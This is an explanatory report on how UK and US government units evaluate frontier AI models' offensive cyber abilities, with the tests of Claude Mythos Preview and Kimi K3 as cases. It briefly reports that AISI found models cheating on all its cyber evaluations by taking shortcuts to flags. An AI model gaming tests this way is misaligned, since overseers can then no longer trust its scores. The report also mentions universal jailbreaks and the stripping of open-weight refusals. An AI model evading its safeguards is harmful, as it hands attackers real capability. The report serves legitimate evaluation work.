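# How governments test the cyber-attack abilities of frontier AI, and how the testing bodies work together

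## What governments test for and which bodies do the testing

Since 2023 several governments have set up evaluation units, teams that test AI models themselves instead of relying on the developer's tests. These units measure the offensive cyber capability of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either alone or by helping a person. The best-known units are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models by law and may also test them.

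Cyber-attack ability is awkward to govern because defenders want it too. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or help an intruder get in, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Governments therefore need to know which parts of an attack a model can carry out, under what conditions, and for which users, not just that it is "good at hacking".

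### The stages of a cyber-attack

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about the target, such as what software it runs and who works there. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit a weakness, for example by emailing a harmful attachment or connecting to an online service. In the breach stage, the attacker exploits the weakness to gain unauthorised access. In the "affect" stage, the attacker carries out their goal, such as copying files, diverting payments or stopping a system from working. Before doing so, a determined attacker usually spreads through the network and tries to take over an administrator's account, because it gives access to most other systems.

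The stages often repeat, and a defender can stop the attack at any of them. A model may be excellent at finding flaws in code and still fail to navigate a network of thirty machines.

The tools an attacker uses matter as much as the stages of the attack. NCSC separates commodity tools, which anyone can find online and use with little training, from bespoke tools, which specialists build for a purpose. Bespoke tools include exploits for "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. An attacker gains modestly from running commodity tools faster and more from finding zero-days, because no fix exists when the attack begins. The Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly every developer treats the ability to find zero-days as a major warning sign in its own safety rules.

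### The four questions

Governments first want to know what a model can do alone. A human crew is limited by its numbers and working hours, while an automated attacker could run against many targets at once without a break. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the horizon for cyber tasks at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

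Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much a model helps a human attacker, as distinct from what it can do on its own. A model that fails alone may still get a beginner past the step where most get stuck, though the same model may add little to an expert's chances. The proper way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which one group works with the model and another with ordinary resources such as a search engine. AISI has published a result of this kind from biology, where non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Confidence intervals in such studies are fairly wide, and each study needs human volunteers, so a unit cannot repeat it for every new model. There is also no agreed threshold for how much uplift is too much. Developers' safety rules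 refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that each firm must judge for itself what those words mean. Most of the rules also concentrate on low-skilled attackers and leave out the expert, well-funded groups that could do the most harm.

The price of an attempt also determines who can afford to make one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, the average run at AISI's largest setting cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular uses a more informative figure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. Evaluators expect this figure to fall at first as they allow longer runs, because more runs succeed, and then to rise as the extra time goes to runs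 that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is the best estimate of what a sensible attacker would pay.

Lastly, governments ask how soon others will have the same ability. A developer can restrict access to its own model, but it cannot control what a competitor releases six months later. Governments worry most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to AISI, recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The gap is the time defenders have to prepare. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, and its developer cannot withdraw or repair copies that others have already downloaded.

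A single test rarely answers all four questions. AISI's Zero Energy test of December 2026, for example, measured what two OpenAI models did alone and what each run cost, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that AISI did not measure how far the models could help a human attacker.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the model solves by recovering a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Security professionals have long used such exercises for training and competition. They suit evaluation units because a computer can mark them by checking whether the model has found the right text. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, from those suitable for a technically minded non-expert to expert tasks that call for at least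 ten years of experience. It runs each task several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

These tasks test each skill in isolation. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each task also gives the model a clear goal, which a real attacker has to work out. Solutions to published exercises circulate online, so a model may have met them in its training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Evaluation units therefore write private tasks, and AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. These are good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders who want to check a government's claim about a model cannot rerun the test.

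A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a multi-step attack can run safely. The model starts at the edge of the network, or with a foothold inside it, and must reach a target such as control of the central servers. Evaluators can count the steps it completes, so they learn something even when no model finishes. AISI's range "The Last Ones", for example, has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking over all of it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag exercises, then moved to building its own ranges because the exercises were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

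Ranges are more realistic than single tasks but still differ greatly from a real company's network. Many have no defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Success on such a range is good evidence that a model can attack small, weakly protected networks, but not that it can attack an organisation with a competent security team watching its systems.

### How the conditions of a test change the result

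Suppose an evaluation unit gives a model a capture-the-flag task in which a line of text is stored in a file behind a small server's faulty login page. The same model can fail or succeed depending on three choices the evaluators make.

A language model by itself only produces text. It can describe how one might examine the login page, but it cannot touch the server. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it run commands, read what comes back and work through many steps. A better scaffold might add a tool for keeping notes, or clearer instructions on how to recover from an error. The difference is large enough to matter. After two weeks of work on a scaffold, AISI raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, and the improved version needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach a 25% success rate. (Tokens are the short pieces of text,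 often parts of words, in which a model reads and writes.)

Evaluators must also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt. A model with a small budget may run out after trying two or three ideas on the login page, while a larger budget lets it rethink failed ideas and try again. Older models gained little from larger budgets because they lost track of what they had done, but AISI and Irregular found that models from about November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

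AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. Another five points would take roughly 45 million more tokens. The samples were too small to determine the curve precisely, and AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold outside cyber tasks. Even so, a low score on a small budget is very weak evidence of what an attacker who uses more tokens could get from the same model.

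The remaining choice is whether to test with the developer's safeguards on. A model on public sale might refuse to attack the server, or a separate filter might cut it off. In safeguards-off testing, the unit uses a version with refusals and misuse filters disabled to see what the model can do. This matters because safeguards fail. AISI reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. A test with safeguards on measures the model's ability and the strength of its protection together, so a refusal can hide a serious ability that a clever user or a thief would reach. Safeguards-off results may still exaggerate the danger from the public product, since its users don't get the unprotected version. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing both before and after they apply safeguards.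 A government can do the same with a closed model only if the developer supplies the unprotected version.

Other test conditions also affect scores, such as whether the model is allowed to use the internet. AISI restricted internet access in its own tests in 2026 after an incident, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). When two units report different scores for the same model, the difference may come only from their set-ups.

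### Evaluation units, cyber authorities and regulators

Three kinds of public body deal with the results, and they may do very different things. One kind, the evaluation unit, measures and reports. AISI, a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and often gets access to them before launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This access depends on developers' agreement, and AISI cannot block a release. It also keeps some distance from policy. When the Trends Report came out, the UK government stated in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

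A cyber authority protects a country's computer systems. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes reports of incidents, publishes advice, helps others block malicious websites and offers operators of critical infrastructure a framework for assessing their risks. A different organisation, the National Cyber Force, is responsible for attack operations, according to an analysis by the UK government.

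A regulator can legally require the companies that make the models to provide information, and it can impose penalties on them.

Britain's AISI and NCSC divided the work in December 2026. AISI published its Zero Energy results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the NCSC, which had advised on the range, issued a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that in the post the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to take unneeded services off the internet and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. All of this advice was for potential victims, and neither body could order the developer to do anything.

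Agencies' roles are less clearly separated in the US. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber authority. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, has its own AI security centre. The White House settled a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that participation is voluntary. The NSA took a key role in the programme, and its deputy director wanted access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. This arrangement differs from AISI's because a developer that agrees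 gives model access to an agency with an interest in breaking into foreign systems as well as defending American ones.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes joint guidance from October 2026 on AI agents that escape their operators' control. Developers must report to CISA where the law on cyber incidents applies to them, but the agencies only invite them to share AI-specific details with CAISI and the NSA.

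| Role | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation unit | AISI, in the science and technology ministry | CAISI, at NIST in the Commerce Department; the NSA also takes part in testing | AI Office, as part of its supervision of models |
| Cyber authority | NCSC | CISA; NSA | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, alongside national authorities |
| Regulator of frontier models | None dedicated to them | None at federal level | AI Office, under the AI Act |

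The EU differs from the others in the table because a single office may both test a model and act against its developer. ENISA has no such authority over AI developers.

The UK set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and it has tested frontier models since November of that year. The US announced the US AI Safety Institute the same month. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, though the institutes' work has changed less than their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials AISI, and the American one became CAISI. The two have kept working together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of a Chinese open-weight model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

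On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October the American centre, CAISI, had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. "Super intelligence" covers exactly the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" did, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

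## The UK tests of Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not release the model generally, but let selected companies use it to test their own defences under its Project Glasswing programme. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on releasing new models, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). European authorities also sought access to the model.

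Anthropic decided who could use the model, so most outsiders could not check its claims, but AISI could because it had access before deployment. Within two weeks of the announcement, AISI published results from its own tasks, run under conditions it had set. It published more results in May, after receiving a newer checkpoint (a version of a model saved at one point in its training). By then it had also tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.5.

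### The April results

AISI began with its capture-the-flag tasks. The full suite has 96 tasks, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 70-task version that AISI uses for comparisons over time. Of those 70, 18 are at the lowest of the four levels, 25 at apprentice level (roughly one to three years in the field), 19 at practitioner level (three to ten years) and 8 at expert level.

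In the April test, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, and averaged the results of five runs per task. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI described this steep rise only as "continued improvement" because other recent models had also been scoring higher on the same tests.

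AISI saw a bigger change on its cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets, or separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the 32-step attack. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build AISI's ranges, according to an AISI statement quoted in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

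Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", finishing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged only about 18 steps, so much of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three it completed.

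The model failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower". That range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The failure is weak evidence about Mythos Preview's ability to attack such equipment because, as AISI pointed out, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and it already had a foothold inside. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

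### The newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, so within weeks a second company had a model that could complete that range.

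| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | about 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | about 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | about 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | about 7–65% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from AISI's counts using the exact binomial method and are not AISI's own figures. They show which success rates are compatible with the results. For three successes in ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the interval is about 7% to 65%. If a model's true success rate were below 7%, it would succeed three or more times in ten attempts less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were above 65%, three or fewer successes would be just as rare.

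Ten attempts are therefore too few to rank the models in the table. The newer checkpoint had twice as many successes on "The Last Ones" as the first, but if the two were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). The result on "Cooling Tower" makes real improvement more likely, but it also rests on few attempts. Even no successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%.

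Even one complete run in ten attempts is enough to show that the model can carry out the attack on that network. For a government worried about misuse, this may matter more than the exact success rate, because an attacker can try again. With a true success rate of 30%, ten attempts would bring at least one success 97% of the time, and even at 7% the chance would be about one in two. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the campaign.

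More runs would narrow the intervals. Thirty successes in 100 attempts, for example, would give an interval of about 21% to 40%. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 100 runs at that price would cost about $8,500. That is a small sum for a government, though the total grows with each model and range tested. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. However, more runs on one network would not show how a model would do on a different one.

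The May results also show that governments need continuing access to a model, because a single test before launch can go out of date within weeks. Both checkpoints had the same public name, and a unit that had tested only the first would have reported that no model could yet complete "Cooling Tower". AISI warned that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

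### How AISI calculates a time horizon

Range results show what one model can do, but two ranges are too few to measure a trend. AISI uses the time horizon to measure trends. It adapted the method from METR, an American research non-profit that measures AI models on software work. The calculation has four steps.

First, AISI needs to know how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. This is an improvement on its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which used only estimates.

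Second, the model attempts the tasks. AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, so that it can compare new models with older ones under the same conditions.

Third, AISI relates success to task length. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a fitted curve describes the decline. A common choice is the logistic curve, which can be written as

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / h50)^b)

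Here p(L) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time L, h50 (the 50% horizon) is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(L) to 0.8 and solving for L gives an 80% horizon of h50 × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The two figures can differ greatly for the same model, so it matters which one a headline uses. AISI's May post uses 80%, because a model that fails half the time is less useful to an attacker, or to anyone else, than one that usually works.

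Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI expected the model, given 2.5 million tokens, to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and are similar to those in AISI's test suite. The figure does not apply to every 16-minute security task, because the time a task takes a person does not always match how hard it is for a model.

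Fourth, AISI plots the horizons of the leading models against time and fits an exponential curve:

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/d)

The horizon at the start is h0, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. The horizon is twice h0 after d months and four times h0 after 2d months. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with a slope of 1/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

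AISI estimated d at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. With a doubling time of eight months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year; with 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of almost six. Part of the change may come from the choice of period. The eight-month figure in the Trends Report uses models going back to early 2023, whereas the February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Leaving out the slower early years shortens the estimated doubling time even if nothing changed between November and February.

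Other researchers have reached similar figures with different tasks. Peters (2025), in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, described a June 2025 estimate of a doubling time of about five months, based on five sets of tasks. He gave each model only one attempt per task. A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

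| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | from early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | from late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | 50% | from 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | 50% | from 2024 | 5.7 months |
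| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 80% | from late 2024 | 4.2 months |

These estimates are not fully independent, because they all use METR's method and many of the same models. But they come from different tasks and different human experts, and every estimate that focuses on recent models falls between four and six months. AISI also recalculated its February figure leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the trend.

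### How far Mythos Preview broke the trend

The formula shows how surprising the spring results were. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. To reach eight hours, or 480 minutes, the horizon would have to grow 30-fold, which takes about 4.9 doublings (2^4.9 ≈ 30). At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take about 23 months, until August 2027. At the older rate of eight months per doubling, it would take more than three years.

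Mythos Preview reached that point about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. AISI rated six of the suite's tasks at eight hours or more. In its tests, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the same limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

This projection is simple arithmetic on AISI's figures, and AISI did not publish it. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 also exaggerates the surprise, because that model was behind the best cyber models of its time. But this explains only part of the gap. For February's trend to reach eight hours in seven months, the best model of September 2025 would have needed an 80% horizon of nearly three hours. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found that even Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from 2026, had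 horizons of about three hours at the much easier 50% success rate.

Six tasks are also a small sample. If each task is scored as solved or not solved, and the six are treated as a random sample from many similar eight-hour tasks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, well below the 80% that an eight-hour horizon requires. So Mythos Preview can do tasks of that length, but AISI's suite cannot show how reliably it would do others like them.

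A later estimate suggests a smaller break from the trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, put the horizon at the frontier at roughly two hours with the same 2.5-million-token limit. That seems low given the success on all the tasks four times as long. One likely reason is that AISI fits the curve to the whole suite, so failures on shorter tasks lower the estimate. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The later fit also includes a statistical penalty, which normally restrains extreme estimates. Going from 16 minutes to two hours takes 2.9 doublings, or nearly 14 months at February's rate. By this measure, the frontier was still ahead of the trend, but by months rather than well over a year.

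AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Developments later in the year suggested a faster trend. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI was reporting by December that cyber capabilities had advanced faster than its forecasts, which it had repeatedly raised during 2026.

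### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. AISI's capture-the-flag suite was nearly saturated by May 2026. Its longest task takes a human expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost never failed on the long tasks. To calculate a horizon, evaluators need to see where success begins to fall. If a model solves every task, the data cannot determine b in the logistic curve, and the true horizon could be 12 hours or many times that. AISI therefore showed very large upper error bars for both models.

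The token limit allowed AISI to keep measuring time horizons for a while. AISI said that without the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate time horizons at all. But the limit also means that AISI's best-known trend describes models that were deliberately restricted to few tokens.

In the summer it became clear how small the budget of 2.5 million tokens was. When AISI raised it to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of frontier models rose from about two hours to about 14. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a human needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and some failures on those tasks show only that the budget ran out. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than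 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects the measured speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the year to mid-2026, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. As an illustration, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months, although AISI's 4.7 months came from an earlier group of models. Governments that plan around the 4.7-month figure should know that it applies to one token budget and one set of tasks.

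The horizon is also uncertain because AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and a faster or slower expert would have given those tasks a different length. If an "eight-hour" task really takes a good specialist four hours, the horizon is shorter too. The error matters less for the doubling time, because overestimating every task's length by the same factor would not change the slope of the line. It would matter if experts misjudged long tasks, for which AISI has the fewest timings, more than short ones.

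In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the flag by a shortcut can pass without showing the skill the task was meant to test, so AISI has to read records of the attempts as well as count the passes.

The ranges were also nearing saturation. NIST reported that by August 2026 four publicly released closed models had solved "The Last Ones", the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had already become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a public set of tasks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

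Government testing units have to replace their tests about as fast as the models improve, which is expensive. Longer tasks take longer to build, and timing an expert on a 40-hour task means paying a scarce specialist for 40 hours, ideally several times over. AISI responded by making its networks harder. Its later Zero Energy range has stronger controls, which Infosecurity Magazine contrasted with the planted attack path in "The Last Ones".

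The ranges used in the spring also lacked defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argued that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. AISI agreed in April. It said that undefended ranges would soon stop separating the strongest models, and it planned new ones with monitoring and real-time incident response. Leaving out defenders probably makes the models look more capable than they are, but only a test with defenders could show by how much. A noisy attack that succeeds in three of ten attempts on an unmonitored network might never succeed against a competent security team, though a model might also respond to monitoring by attacking more carefully.

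### Was the model overhyped?

Many security professionals thought the reaction to Mythos was exaggerated. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Reuters that Mythos was a real technical advance but that what was known about its use in the field did not justify the reaction. A vulnerability researcher with early access said that AI had for months, if not years, been finding more flaws than people could deal with, and that the hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and repairing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that most threats still did not rely on AI.

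Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews. In one exercise covering more than 7,000 open-source software projects, the model caused crashes in about 600 and found ten severe vulnerabilities. That was far more than earlier Claude models had managed, but well short of the thousands claimed. Anthropic itself had judged that one of the discoveries it showcased, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

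AISI's results neither confirm nor refute this criticism, because AISI measured whether the model could complete set tasks and carry an attack through a simulated network, and did not count flaws in real software. Anthropic may well have oversold its list of vulnerabilities, but that would not change the model's three complete runs on "The Last Ones".

The tests bear more directly on whether smaller models can achieve similar results at lower cost. Research by the company Aisle concluded that they could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos might be the best overall AI model for cybersecurity*. That may be right for finding flaws in a given piece of code, but AISI's range tested whether a model could keep a long attack going without help. In April, no other model AISI had tested could finish it. GPT-5.5 ended that lead within weeks, which supports the critics who thought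 the public debate had focused too much on one product. It is not very reassuring about the risk, because the ability is harder to control when more companies have it.

AISI's view of the real-world danger was closer to the sceptics' than it appeared from the headlines. AISI had said from the start that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI and the NCSC also gave advice that applied whether or not Mythos was a unique threat. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and referred them to Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for basic protection. The NCSC separately published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

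The sceptics' case was weakest on who can carry out an attack. The same researcher who played down the novelty told Reuters that Mythos found more with simpler instructions, whereas earlier models had needed detailed ones, and that this lowered the barrier to entry. On 11 May Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown software flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. Mythos's computing demands still limited its use, but Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected them to ease fairly quickly. AISI's spring tests could not show how much the model would help an attacker, because they measured it working alone.

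In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly by holding the model back. But he objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first, and that the fifty or so firms it had chosen could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. AISI's access let the British government assess the model independently but gave it no say in Anthropic's choice.

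## The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026

AISI needed Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could keep from the public. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run or modify it. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities. They found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June.

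### The two tests

The assessment is based on two tests, the public benchmark ExploitBench and AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". The institutes did not say which of them ran each test.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

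*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking it over. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the developers' repair. It must then work backwards from the repair to an attack on the unrepaired version, with all of V8's normal protections switched on.

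The benchmark awards credit for 16 abilities, grouped into five stages. The model must get the program to run the faulty code, trigger the fault, gain some control over memory inside the engine's protected area, extend that control beyond the protected area, and finally run code of its own choosing. A computer checks every stage, so a model gains nothing by claiming success. For the memory stages, for example, the computer hides a random value and checks whether the model's program can retrieve it. Each attempt ends after 300 turns, a turn being one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a spending limit would penalise expensive models, and a time limit would penalise those with slow servers.

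Kimi K3 scored 32%, entirely from the earlier stages, and achieved no full takeovers. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, that result would still be compatible with a true takeover rate of up to about 9%. Among eight publicly available models in Lee and Brumley's own tests in May, only GPT-5.5 achieved a full takeover, on one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool. Mythos Preview achieved 18. By this measure, Kimi K3 performed about as well as most public models had two months earlier, though the two sets of tests may have used different settings.

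In ExploitBench, the model learns at the start where the flaw is, so the benchmark does not test whether it can find an unknown one. The result is most relevant to the days or weeks after a software maker issues a fix, when many users have not yet installed it. The benchmark also covers only Chrome's engine, which is unusually well protected, so a model that fails there may still succeed against a poorly maintained business application.

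Kimi K3's range result was more worrying. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, as AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview three months earlier. Ten attempts are again too few for a ranking. The first Mythos checkpoint completed the range three times, but if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 58% of the time. The average number of steps completed separates them better. Kimi K3 averaged 17, closer to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in AISI's April tests than to Mythos Preview's 22.

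### The comparison with closed models

Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models included in the averages. Without the names, outsiders cannot check the comparison or work out how old a closed model would have to be to match Kimi K3 on ExploitBench.

The American models also ran with their safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not need to be disabled, because they did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and it probably overstates the difference in what an ordinary criminal could get from them. A weaker model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses, if the refusals are hard enough to get around.

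CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A formula with this property is

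P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

where P is the chance of success, a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is 400 points better succeeds about 91% of the time. The advantage of such a scale is that it can combine results from different tests. For Kimi K3, though, CAISI had only ExploitBench to put into it, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. It also assumes that skill at attacking a browser engine is a fair guide to the rest of a model's cyber ability.

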